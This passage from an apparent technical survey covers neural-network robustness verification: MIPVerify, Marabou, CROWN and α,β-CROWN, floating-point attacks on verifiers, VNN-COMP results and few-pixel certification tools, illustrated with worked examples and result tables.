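*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used GeoCert to certify the fairness of a network that its owner keeps secret. If a bank uses a network to decide on loans, for example, FairProof certifies a radius for each applicant within which the other features can change without the decision depending on a sensitive feature, such as gender. It fixes the sensitive feature at each possible value in turn, runs GeoCert on the remaining features, and takes the smallest radius. This radius is valid only if the applicant gets the same decision at every value of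 the sensitive feature; otherwise, the correct radius is zero.

The bank then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the certificate is correct for the network the bank has committed to. The only other thing the proof reveals about the network is how many facets the search went through. Proving that a quadratic program was solved correctly would take a lot of computation, so FairProof uses distances to planes instead. The facet that the straight line crosses then has a value no larger than before, so the search still stops at or below the true radius, and the certificate is a valid lower bound but no longer exact.

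For a German credit data set, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes, and customers can check such proofs in seconds. But the networks had only 6 or 10 hidden units. The bank also has to compute a point in every region and on every facet before it can answer any applicants, and the number of regions and facets grows exponentially with the number of units.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) avoids this growth by building its proofs on CROWN instead of a search through regions. Its system proves robustness for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and a customer can check the proof in ten seconds. Like FairProof, CROWN gives only lower bounds.

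## Constraint solvers that compute the closest adversarial example

On the small networks where Jordan and colleagues timed GeoCert, a mixed-integer solver found the exact radius faster. Such solvers are general-purpose programs that look for values that satisfy a list of constraints. Researchers write each layer and ReLU unit of the network as constraints. The solver can then check whether an adversarial example exists within each of a series of fixed distances, or it can minimise the distance directly.

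### Bisection with yes-or-no answers

Reluplex, published in 2017, is an exact verifier that solves linear equations combined with ReLU constraints. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used it to measure how far the distortion found by a standard attack was from the true minimum.

They ran a binary search between 0 and the distance of an adversarial example found by the CW attack, and stopped when the lower and upper bounds were within 0.001 of each other. The search takes at most six queries when it starts from an L∞ distance of 0.042, and can take 13 when it starts from an L1 distance of 7.5.

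L1 queries are also harder. Reluplex had no absolute-value function, so Carlini and colleagues wrote |x| as ReLU(2x) − x, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units, with 24 in each layer, and was 97% accurate.

For each of ten images, they searched for the closest input with each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network and norm. One network was trained normally and the other on adversarial examples. The table includes only the searches that finished, and the last column is the average of the reductions from those individual searches.

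| Training and norm | Finished | CW attack, mean distance | True minimum, mean distance | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| normal, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| adversarial, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was therefore fairly close to optimal on average, but in many cases the true closest example was 30% or 40% nearer, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true closest example, gradient descent reached it, but random starting steps helped little.

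For the normal network in L∞, the finished searches had closer adversarial examples on average. CW's mean distance was 0.042 in those 38 cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the average gap could be different for the unfinished searches.

In the 35 L∞ cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result for those images. But the minimum distance fell in seven of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

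### Reusing conflicts from larger radii

Jordan and colleagues pointed out that each of these queries normally starts from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed how to reuse some of the work from earlier queries. They built their method into Marabou, a verification toolkit whose developers include two of Reluplex's creators.

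Marabou splits a query into cases by fixing ReLU units as on or off. When it proves that a case contains no adversarial example, it can record that combination of states as a conflict. For example, if it finds that no adversarial example within 0.1 has unit 3 on and unit 7 off, the same is true within 0.05, because every input within 0.05 is also within 0.1. A later search at 0.05 that fixes unit 3 as on can then immediately fix unit 7 as on.

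Conflicts found at a smaller radius can't be reused at a larger one, since the larger region contains new inputs. Bisection both raises and lowers the radius, so each query reuses conflicts only from earlier queries with larger radii. A separate Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver checks the current combination of states against these conflicts.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST images and a fully connected network with two layers of 256 units, again to a precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, and inherited conflicts ruled out a case or fixed a unit's state about eight times. More than 800 images remained unsolved, although the network is tiny by current standards.

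### Writing a ReLU unit as linear constraints

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, which can directly minimise the distance from an input to an adversarial example. A mixed-integer program minimises a function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU isn't linear, but linear constraints can describe it with the help of one variable that must be 0 or 1.

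Let z be the unit's input and y = max(0, z) its output. Suppose z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. With a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining constraint holds because z is between l and u.

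Encoding the distance requires no further 0-or-1 variables. For L∞, the program minimises a variable ε that must be at least as large as the change in every entry. For L1, it gives each entry its own variable, at least as large as the change in that entry, and minimises their sum. L2 requires a solver that can handle a quadratic objective.

### A network with two units solved by hand

An example network has one input x between 0 and 1, and the original input is 0.5. Its two units compute y₁ = max(0, x − 0.6) and y₂ = max(0, 0.3 − x). The margin is 0.2 − y₁ − y₂, so the label changes when y₁ + y₂ reaches 0.2. This happens at x = 0.8, which is 0.3 from the original input, and at x = 0.1, which is 0.4 from it.

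The solver starts without this information. It first relaxes the problem by letting a₁ and a₂ take any value between 0 and 1. For the first unit, l is −0.6 and u is 0.4. At x = 0.5 with a₁ = 0.5, the constraints allow y₁ to be 0.2, although the real unit outputs 0. The relaxed problem therefore has a solution at distance 0. This gives a first lower bound of 0 on the distance, but the solution isn't an adversarial example.

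The solver then creates two subproblems, one with the first unit fixed as off and one with it fixed as on, and relaxes only the second unit. With the first unit off, the relaxed constraints limit y₂ to at most 0.3 × (1 − x). This bound reaches 0.2 at x = 0.333, a distance of 0.167. With the first unit on, the relaxed optimum is at x = 0.714, a distance of 0.214. The solver next splits the subproblem with the first unit off, because its optimum is smaller.

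| Split | New subproblems and their relaxed optima | Closest adversarial example so far | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | both units relaxed: 0 | none | 0 |
| unit 1 | off: 0.167; on: 0.214 | none | 0.167 |
| unit 2, with unit 1 off | off: impossible; on: 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.214 |
| unit 2, with unit 1 on | off: 0.3; on: impossible | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Once both units have fixed states, nothing is relaxed, so 0.4 and 0.3 are distances to real adversarial examples. The solver finds the one at 0.4 first but has to continue, because the other subproblem might contain an example as close as 0.214.

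Tighter bounds would have made the last split unnecessary. When the first unit is on, x is at least 0.6, so the second unit's input is at most −0.3 and the unit must be off. A solver that recalculates l and u at this point gets 0.3 immediately.

### Branch and bound as a relative of A*

This procedure is called branch and bound. The open subproblems correspond to A*'s frontier, and each subproblem's relaxed optimum corresponds to the total f(n). Relaxing a problem only adds solutions, so the relaxed minimum can't exceed the true one, just as f(n) can't exceed the length of the shortest path through n when the estimate is admissible. Fixing another unit only removes solutions, so a subproblem's optimum is never below that of the problem it came from. The smallest relaxed optimum among the open subproblems is therefore always a lower bound on the maximum safe radius.

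The main difference is that DeepGame branches on pixel changes, while branch and bound branches on the states of units. DeepGame's bound therefore covers only grid images, whereas each branch-and-bound subproblem contains every input consistent with the states fixed so far. If k units can switch, there are at most 2^k complete combinations of states, regardless of the number of pixels. The relaxed problem also measures distance from the original image directly, so it avoids the problem that straight-line distances can cause for DeepGame in L2.

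Solving a subproblem takes much more computation than querying the network, because each one is a linear or quadratic program. Practical solvers often follow one branch to the end to find an adversarial example early, rather than always choosing the subproblem with the smallest optimum. They then discard every subproblem whose optimal solution is no closer to the original input than that example.

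A tutorial published with MIPVerify includes the log of such a search. The commercial solver Gurobi searches for the image closest to a handwritten 7, in L∞ distance, that the network labels as a 9. The network has 60 units that each need a 0-or-1 variable.

| Seconds | Subproblems explored | Closest adversarial example | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.0711 | 0 |
| 12 | 546 | 0.0540 | 0 |
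| 15 | 683 | 0.0540 | 0.0045 |
| 30 | 1,801 | 0.0540 | 0.0220 |
| 38 | 2,586 | 0.0461 | 0.0325 |
| 52 | 3,276 | 0.0461 | 0.0461 |

The search found the closest adversarial example after 38 seconds and took another 14 to prove that nothing was closer. Stopping it at 12 seconds would have given a good upper bound but a useless lower bound. Allowing any wrong label gave the same minimum distance, so 0.0461 is this image's maximum safe radius.

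For the same image and target label, the minimum was 4.64 in L1, which took 56 seconds to find, and 0.705 in L2, which took 815 seconds. A yes-or-no query can be far quicker. Proving that no image within 0.03 in L∞ gets the label 9 took 0.6 seconds in total. However, bisection makes most of its queries close to the true radius, where they tend to be hardest.

### MIPVerify's speed and coverage

On MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units, MIPVerify found minimum L∞ distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Tjeng and colleagues took Reluplex's times from an earlier paper, so different hardware may explain part of the gap. They also compared verifiers that only bound the distance, and the best lower bound was less than half the true minimum L∞ distance.

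The results on larger networks come from yes-or-no queries at a fixed L∞ radius, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Before the main search, MIPVerify bounds the input of each unit, as Fast-Lip does. Units that can't switch within the radius need no 0-or-1 variable. It uses interval arithmetic first and solves a linear program only for units still undecided.

| Network | Radius | ReLU units | Units that might switch | Mean seconds per image |
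|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained for certification | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, same design, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 |

The number of units that might switch predicts the solving time better than the network's size does. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise gives MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of such units. On the network with 500 units, the solver timed out for 16% of images. After Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the network's first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, the solver timed out for only 3%, and the network's test error barely changed.

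The residual network is the exception: it has many units that might switch, yet its average time is short. The solver reached the time limit for just 0.31% of images. However, the network classified only 27% of the test images correctly, and misclassified images need no proof.

For several networks, MIPVerify determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images had an adversarial example within the allowed radius, which shows how often attacks miss one that exists. One network, trained for a radius of 0.4, classified 73.9% of the images correctly, but 22.9% of all images were classified correctly and had an adversarial example within that radius. PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient while staying within the radius, failed to find an adversarial example for about 43% of these vulnerable images. It missed most often when the closest adversarial example was near the edge of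 the allowed region. On a similar network with a radius of 0.1, an attack missed far fewer images. The total error measured with the attack was 4.11%, and the true value was 4.38%.

### Rounding and the meaning of an exact answer

An exact solver searches all real-valued inputs, but an image file stores only whole grey levels. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the minimum over real-valued inputs is a lower bound on the minimum over valid image files. The solver's minimum therefore never overstates how robust the network is to changes in image files. For the handwritten 7, the minimum of 0.0461 is 11.75 grey levels out of 255, so an adversarial image file must change some pixel by at least 12 levels.

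Rounding can produce errors in the unsafe direction. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 because 2020 is too small to affect the first sum, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 2020. The solver and the deployed network both round, and they often perform operations in different orders.

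Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network that exploits this effect. One of its units computes ω + 1 − ω for a huge weight ω. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver can lose the 1 and get 0. They tried 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω each, and ran MIPVerify with three solvers. Every time, MIPVerify reported that no adversarial example existed in the input range, although one did.

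Weights that large would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread each one over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a product of 2⁵⁴ needs weights of only about 2. The resulting networks still made all three solvers give wrong results in more than 92% of cases at that size, and in all cases at larger ones. The same construction can hide a backdoor activated by a bright top-left pixel in an MNIST classifier, without affecting the verifier's results.

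To defend against this attack, they suggest adding tiny random changes to the weights, which disrupts the exact cancellation. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

Verifiers can give false verdicts on ordinary networks as well as specially built ones. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained ordinary convolutional networks to be robust and attacked MIPVerify's verdicts on them. They first dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used MIPVerify to find the input within the radius that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they changed that input at random by about 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding changed its label.

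The experiment tested the attack on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of which involved one fast algorithm with larger rounding errors. Each implementation needed its own adversarial examples, so a certificate for "the network" doesn't fully specify which program it covers.

One could verify a slightly larger radius than necessary, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has proved that such a buffer is large enough, and someone who controls the weights can make the errors larger. A small buffer might well have been enough for their dimmed images, which sit almost exactly on the limit. CROWN, a bounded verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its approximations left some margin. However,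 Jia and Rinard also built a network that fooled CROWN.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images, which addresses another possible objection, that dimmed images are artificial.

### Why Lipschitz-based search has the same problem

The estimates in DeepGame and in GeoCert's second version divide a margin by a Lipschitz constant, which bounds the network's slope in exact arithmetic. Rounded outputs jump between storable numbers, which in 32-bit arithmetic are about 10⁻⁷ apart near 1. If such a jump occurs between two inputs that are 10⁻¹⁰ apart, the slope between them is about 1,000. Closer inputs give steeper slopes, so no constant derived from the weights alone can bound them.

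Loose Lipschitz constants do not always leave enough room to absorb floating-point errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* tested this on a formally verified certifier that calculates without rounding. The certifier issued false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary image files at the usual radii found no false certificates.

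The result changed when an attacker could alter the weights. The attack adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracts the effect in the output layer. This leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another image within that radius that the network labeled differently, so those certificates were false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates.

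The paper's remedy keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and raises the required margin by a proven bound on the rounding error at every input within the radius. This lowered the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST and from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 share was 33.0% when the method also used measurements from a more precise run of the network. Each check took milliseconds. A* could subtract the same kind of bound from the margin before dividing by the constant, as long as the bound holds throughout the region the estimate covers.

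Uniform-cost search on a grid avoids the problem if it runs the deployed program itself on every state. It needs no constant, and it takes each label from the program's output, which reflects any rounding. The result then holds for that program on those grid points, provided that the program is deterministic.

### Sound arithmetic and checkable proofs

Most current exact verifiers, including Marabou, assume that the network and the verifier both calculate without rounding. ERAN is one exception, because it can include rounding errors in its bounds. But according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ERAN's 32-bit mode verified 90% of images on an MNIST network and at most 0.02% on each of four other networks.

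A software verifier can also check the network's code as an ordinary program, modeling each rounded operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 problems. Without extra models of the mathematical functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also 121 wrong ones.

When a solver reports that no adversarial example exists, a checkable proof guards against errors in the solver. For a search that splits on ReLU states, the proof is a tree with a contradiction at the end of each branch. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that checking Marabou's proofs relies on this tree and the Farkas lemma. The lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction.

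In the network solved by hand, both units can't be on at once, because that would require x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.3. Rewriting the second inequality as −x ≥ −0.3 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≥ 0.3, which is false. Each inequality has a weight of 1 in this sum, and a checker only has to multiply and add to verify the contradiction. To prove that the network is safe up to 0.25, the tree needs at most four such contradictions, one for each combination of the two units' states.

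*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking one contradiction takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the weights as exact fractions so the checker doesn't round. It also proves that when constraints on d variables contradict each other, at most d + 1 of them are enough to show the contradiction.

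The whole proof can still be huge, because its size depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use, which made Marabou's proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks.

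The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, so researchers have written a separate one in Imandra, a language in which they can prove the checker correct.

An exact checker would reject any supposed proof that Zombori and colleagues' network is robust, because the claim is false in exact arithmetic. It might not catch Jia and Rinard's cases, where the network may be robust in exact arithmetic by a tiny margin while the deployed program is not. To cover the program as well, the solver would have to prove that the margin stays above a proven limit on the program's rounding error, not just above zero.

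## Bound propagation at a fixed radius

Mixed-integer solvers slow down sharply as the number of units that could be either active or inactive grows. The leading verifiers therefore first bound the margin over the whole ball around an image, using arithmetic that suits graphics processors, and split units into cases only if this bound is too loose. The best-known bounding method of this kind is CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

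### Two lines for each ReLU

CROWN takes a radius r and computes a lower bound on the margin that holds at every input within r of the original. If the bound is positive, the label can't change within r.

The ReLU's bend makes this difficult, so CROWN encloses each unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

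The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN chooses 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the lines.

If z lies between −0.2 and 0.4, the upper line is (2/3)(z + 0.2) and the lower line is z. At z = 0.1 the unit outputs 0.1, and the lines allow any output from 0.1 to 0.2. At z = −0.2 the unit outputs 0, and the lines allow any output from −0.2 to 0.

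To bound the margin, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the units' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN repeats the substitution until only the entries of the image remain. The bound is the lowest value of the resulting linear function over the ball, which is its value at the original minus r times the dual norm of its coefficients. Since the lines depend on l and u, CROWN first applies the same procedure to the units of each layer in turn, from input to output.

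An example network has one input x, originally 0.5, and two units, y₁ = max(0, x − 0.4) and y₂ = max(0, x − 0.5). The margin is 0.05 + y₁ − y₂, which never falls below 0.05, so the label never changes. At a radius of 0.3, x lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first unit's input then lies between −0.2 and 0.4, as in the example above. The second unit's input lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and its upper line is 0.5(x − 0.2). CROWN gets

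margin ≥ 0.05 + (x − 0.4) − 0.5(x − 0.2) = 0.5x − 0.25.

The lowest value is −0.15, at x = 0.2, so CROWN can't certify the radius even though it is safe.

Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN that gives both lines the same slope. In this example its bound is −0.083, which is better than CROWN's. The CROWN paper reports that choosing the lower slope separately for each unit gives larger certified distances, but the choice doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. CROWN also finds lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan units, so unlike GeoCert, it isn't limited to ReLU networks.

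### Adjusting the slopes and splitting units

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that builds on CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find slopes that raise the final bound. It adjusts the slopes of many units together, including those that determine l and u in later layers. In the example, a slope of 0.5 for the first unit makes x cancel out, and the margin is at least −0.05 everywhere. No other slope does better.

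The tool then splits the second unit into two cases. If it is off, y₂ is 0, and a slope of 0 for the first unit gives a margin of at least 0.05. If it is on, y₂ equals x − 0.5, and a slope of 1 gives a margin of at least 0.15. Both bounds are positive, so the network is safe up to 0.3.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.25 |
| CROWN | −0.15 |
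| Fast-Lin | −0.083 |
| Best slope | −0.05 |
| Best slope, second unit split | 0.05 |

Splitting the first unit would have been less useful. When it is off, the bound becomes 0.05 − 0.5(x − 0.2), whose lowest value is −0.25 at x = 0.8. But the first unit is on at x = 0.8, so that input belongs to the other case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) accounts for the condition each split imposes by adding a term to the bound, here β(x − 0.4) with β at least 0. This term is never positive while the first unit is off, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the bound rises to −0.05. The tool would still have to split the second unit or recompute its lines for the smaller range of x.

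Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case. Wang and colleagues replaced these programs with bound propagation and gradient steps, which a graphics processor can run for many cases at once. Their method was up to 1,000 times faster. α,β-CROWN also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of unit states, and on small networks it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

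Before any splits, α,β-CROWN is a bounded verifier. Each split removes one approximation. Once the tool has split every unit that could switch, the network is linear in each case, and the best choice of β gives the true minimum. α,β-CROWN is therefore an exact verifier for ReLU networks, given enough time and ignoring rounding errors.

### What the three verdicts establish

A verdict of "safe" at radius r means that every input within r keeps its label, including inputs between grid points. The maximum safe radius is therefore at least r. If r is an L∞ distance, it is also a lower bound in L1 and L2, because the L∞ norm of a change is never larger than its L1 or L2 norm.

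An "unsafe" result includes an adversarial example. The maximum safe radius is at most the distance from the input to that example, which may be well below r. A closer example may still exist, because the tool stops at the first one it finds.

An "unknown" result gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. The tool may have run out of time just before completing a proof, or it may have missed an adversarial example. A stopped run does give a lower bound on the margin. If the run in the example had stopped at −0.05, we would know that no rival label leads by more than 0.05 within the radius, but one might still lead by 0.01.

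Repeated queries bracket the distance to the closest adversarial example. Suppose an attack finds one at an L∞ distance of 0.046, and the verifier then returns "safe" at 0.03 and "unknown" at 0.038. The closest one is between 0.03 and 0.046 away. The query at 0.038 hasn't narrowed this range, but the verifier may still prove that a smaller radius, such as 0.034, is safe.

A bounded verifier can leave a gap that more queries won't close. In the two-unit example, no adversarial example exists at any distance, but CROWN can certify only radii below 0.15, or below 0.2 with the best slopes. Repeated queries would only approach those limits, whereas splitting removes them.

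An A* search doesn't need a radius in advance. It raises a lower bound on the distance during a single run, so stopping early still gives a result. But DeepGame's lower bound applies only to grid images, and its L2 totals can be too high even for those. For the MNIST image of a 4, its lower and upper bounds were 0.012 and 2.84. GeoCert's lower bound also grows during a single run and covers all inputs, but the number of linear regions limits it to small networks.

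### Results from the verification competitions

α,β-CROWN won the yearly verification competition VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 instances in the main track. The table gives results for seven of them, using counts from Ladner and colleagues. Incorrect verdicts include reports of a violation without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Instances solved | Share | Incorrect verdicts |
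|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 61% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, combines bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then CROWN, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. It never splits a unit, yet it solved almost half the instances. Agate, which finished last, had 955 incorrect verdicts, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

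None of the 13 tools is described as using A*, nor is any of the seven ranked in 2025. The tool most similar to DeepGame is ACT, which finished tenth in 2026. Its design draws on Monte Carlo tree search to explore the cases of a branch-and-bound search rather than changes to pixels.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, but only 18 instances used it, and in some of those only one pixel could change. Nearly a third of all instances came from a sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units per network. Many others concerned aircraft controllers, databases or power grids instead of adversarial examples. Finding the maximum safe radius would also require several queries per image, mostly at difficult distances, so the 94% is not the share of images for which α,β-CROWN could find it.

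Results for single benchmarks vary more. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved all 186 aircraft-collision instances and all 1,080 sentence instances. It solved 64.5% of 200 instances on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark and had removed images that plain CROWN could verify.

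A separate test measured how often α,β-CROWN times out when run on every image. The test used six convolutional networks, all trained to be easy to certify, and allowed 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each network.

| Data and L∞ radius | Network | Correctly classified | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
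| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

It settled 95% of the 60,000 queries. But the networks were trained in a way that made them easier to verify and less accurate, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary networks.

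### Incorrect verdicts

A wrong "safe" verdict gives a false lower bound, and the 2025 results probably contain some. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples. That makes 219 verdicts, so their verdicts conflicted on at least 19 instances. Under the main scoring rule, NNV received no penalty and came first on this benchmark. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by up to 0.000001, they counted 19 incorrect results for NNV across the main track. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

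The organisers introduced the second rule because the same counterexample could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. The change also raised the number of incorrect results from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which reports "safe" when sampling and optimisation find no violation. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

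In 2026, a counterexample still earned full points if its output missed the requirement by at most 0.0001, so some "unsafe" verdicts in the results may be near-ties rather than true changes of label. Such a counterexample no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.

Tools that agree may share the same error, so some benchmarks use problems whose answers the organisers already know. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. Another, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that gradient attacks are unlikely to find.

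### Covering many sets of pixels at once

Most competition instances limit how far each input entry can change. Under an L0 limit, an attacker can instead change any t pixels by any amount, and the verifier has to consider every choice of pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Even if pixels could only switch between black and white, so that each set gave just one image to check, the search would take 28 days at one microsecond per query.

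Calzone (2023) and its successor CoVerD (2024), by Yuval Shapira, Dana Drachsler-Cohen and co-workers, check many sets of t pixels at once. They choose a larger set of k pixels, let all of them take any value from 0 to 1, and keep the rest of the image fixed. If a bounded verifier proves that the label can't change, the proof covers every set of t pixels inside the larger one.

A covering design is a collection of k-pixel sets chosen so that every t-pixel set lies inside at least one of them. Seven pixels form 21 pairs, but seven triples cover them all: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. For five-pixel changes to an MNIST image, checking sets of 100 pixels would reduce 2.4 trillion checks to about 32,000 at best. Actual coverings need more because they cover some five-pixel sets more than once.

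When a large set fails, Calzone covers it with smaller sets and tries to verify those. If a set of only t pixels fails, it uses a mixed-integer solver, so the method is exact if the solver is. Calzone chooses the set sizes in advance by measuring the success rate and running time on random samples of each size. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) explains that Calzone could use only coverings that suited its analysis, which excluded some effective constructions. CoVerD can use coverings whose sets differ in size.

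Both tools let all k pixels change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. Suppose the margin is 0.9 and, in a linear bound, four pixels can lower it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The check fails if all four change, because the margin falls to −0.2, but changing only two can't lower it below 0.1. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) built this limit into the bound propagation. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the new version was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

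### FocusBranch

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these verifiers, can also specify some of the changed pixels and leave the others open. For example, it can try to prove that the label stays the same under any five-pixel change that includes pixel 17. One such proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of pixels. If the proof fails, FocusBranch specifies a second pixel, trying each of the 783 possibilities. It can also use covering designs, and it chooses between the two strategies for each image by sampling.

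Deng and colleagues compared it with the 2025 version of CoVerD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They used 11 networks with 384 to 4,504 neurons and a limit of 30 minutes per image. For each network, they left out images they already knew had an adversarial example within the pixel limit. The table shows the totals across the 11 networks.

| Pixels changed | Cases | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD (2025 version) |
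|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

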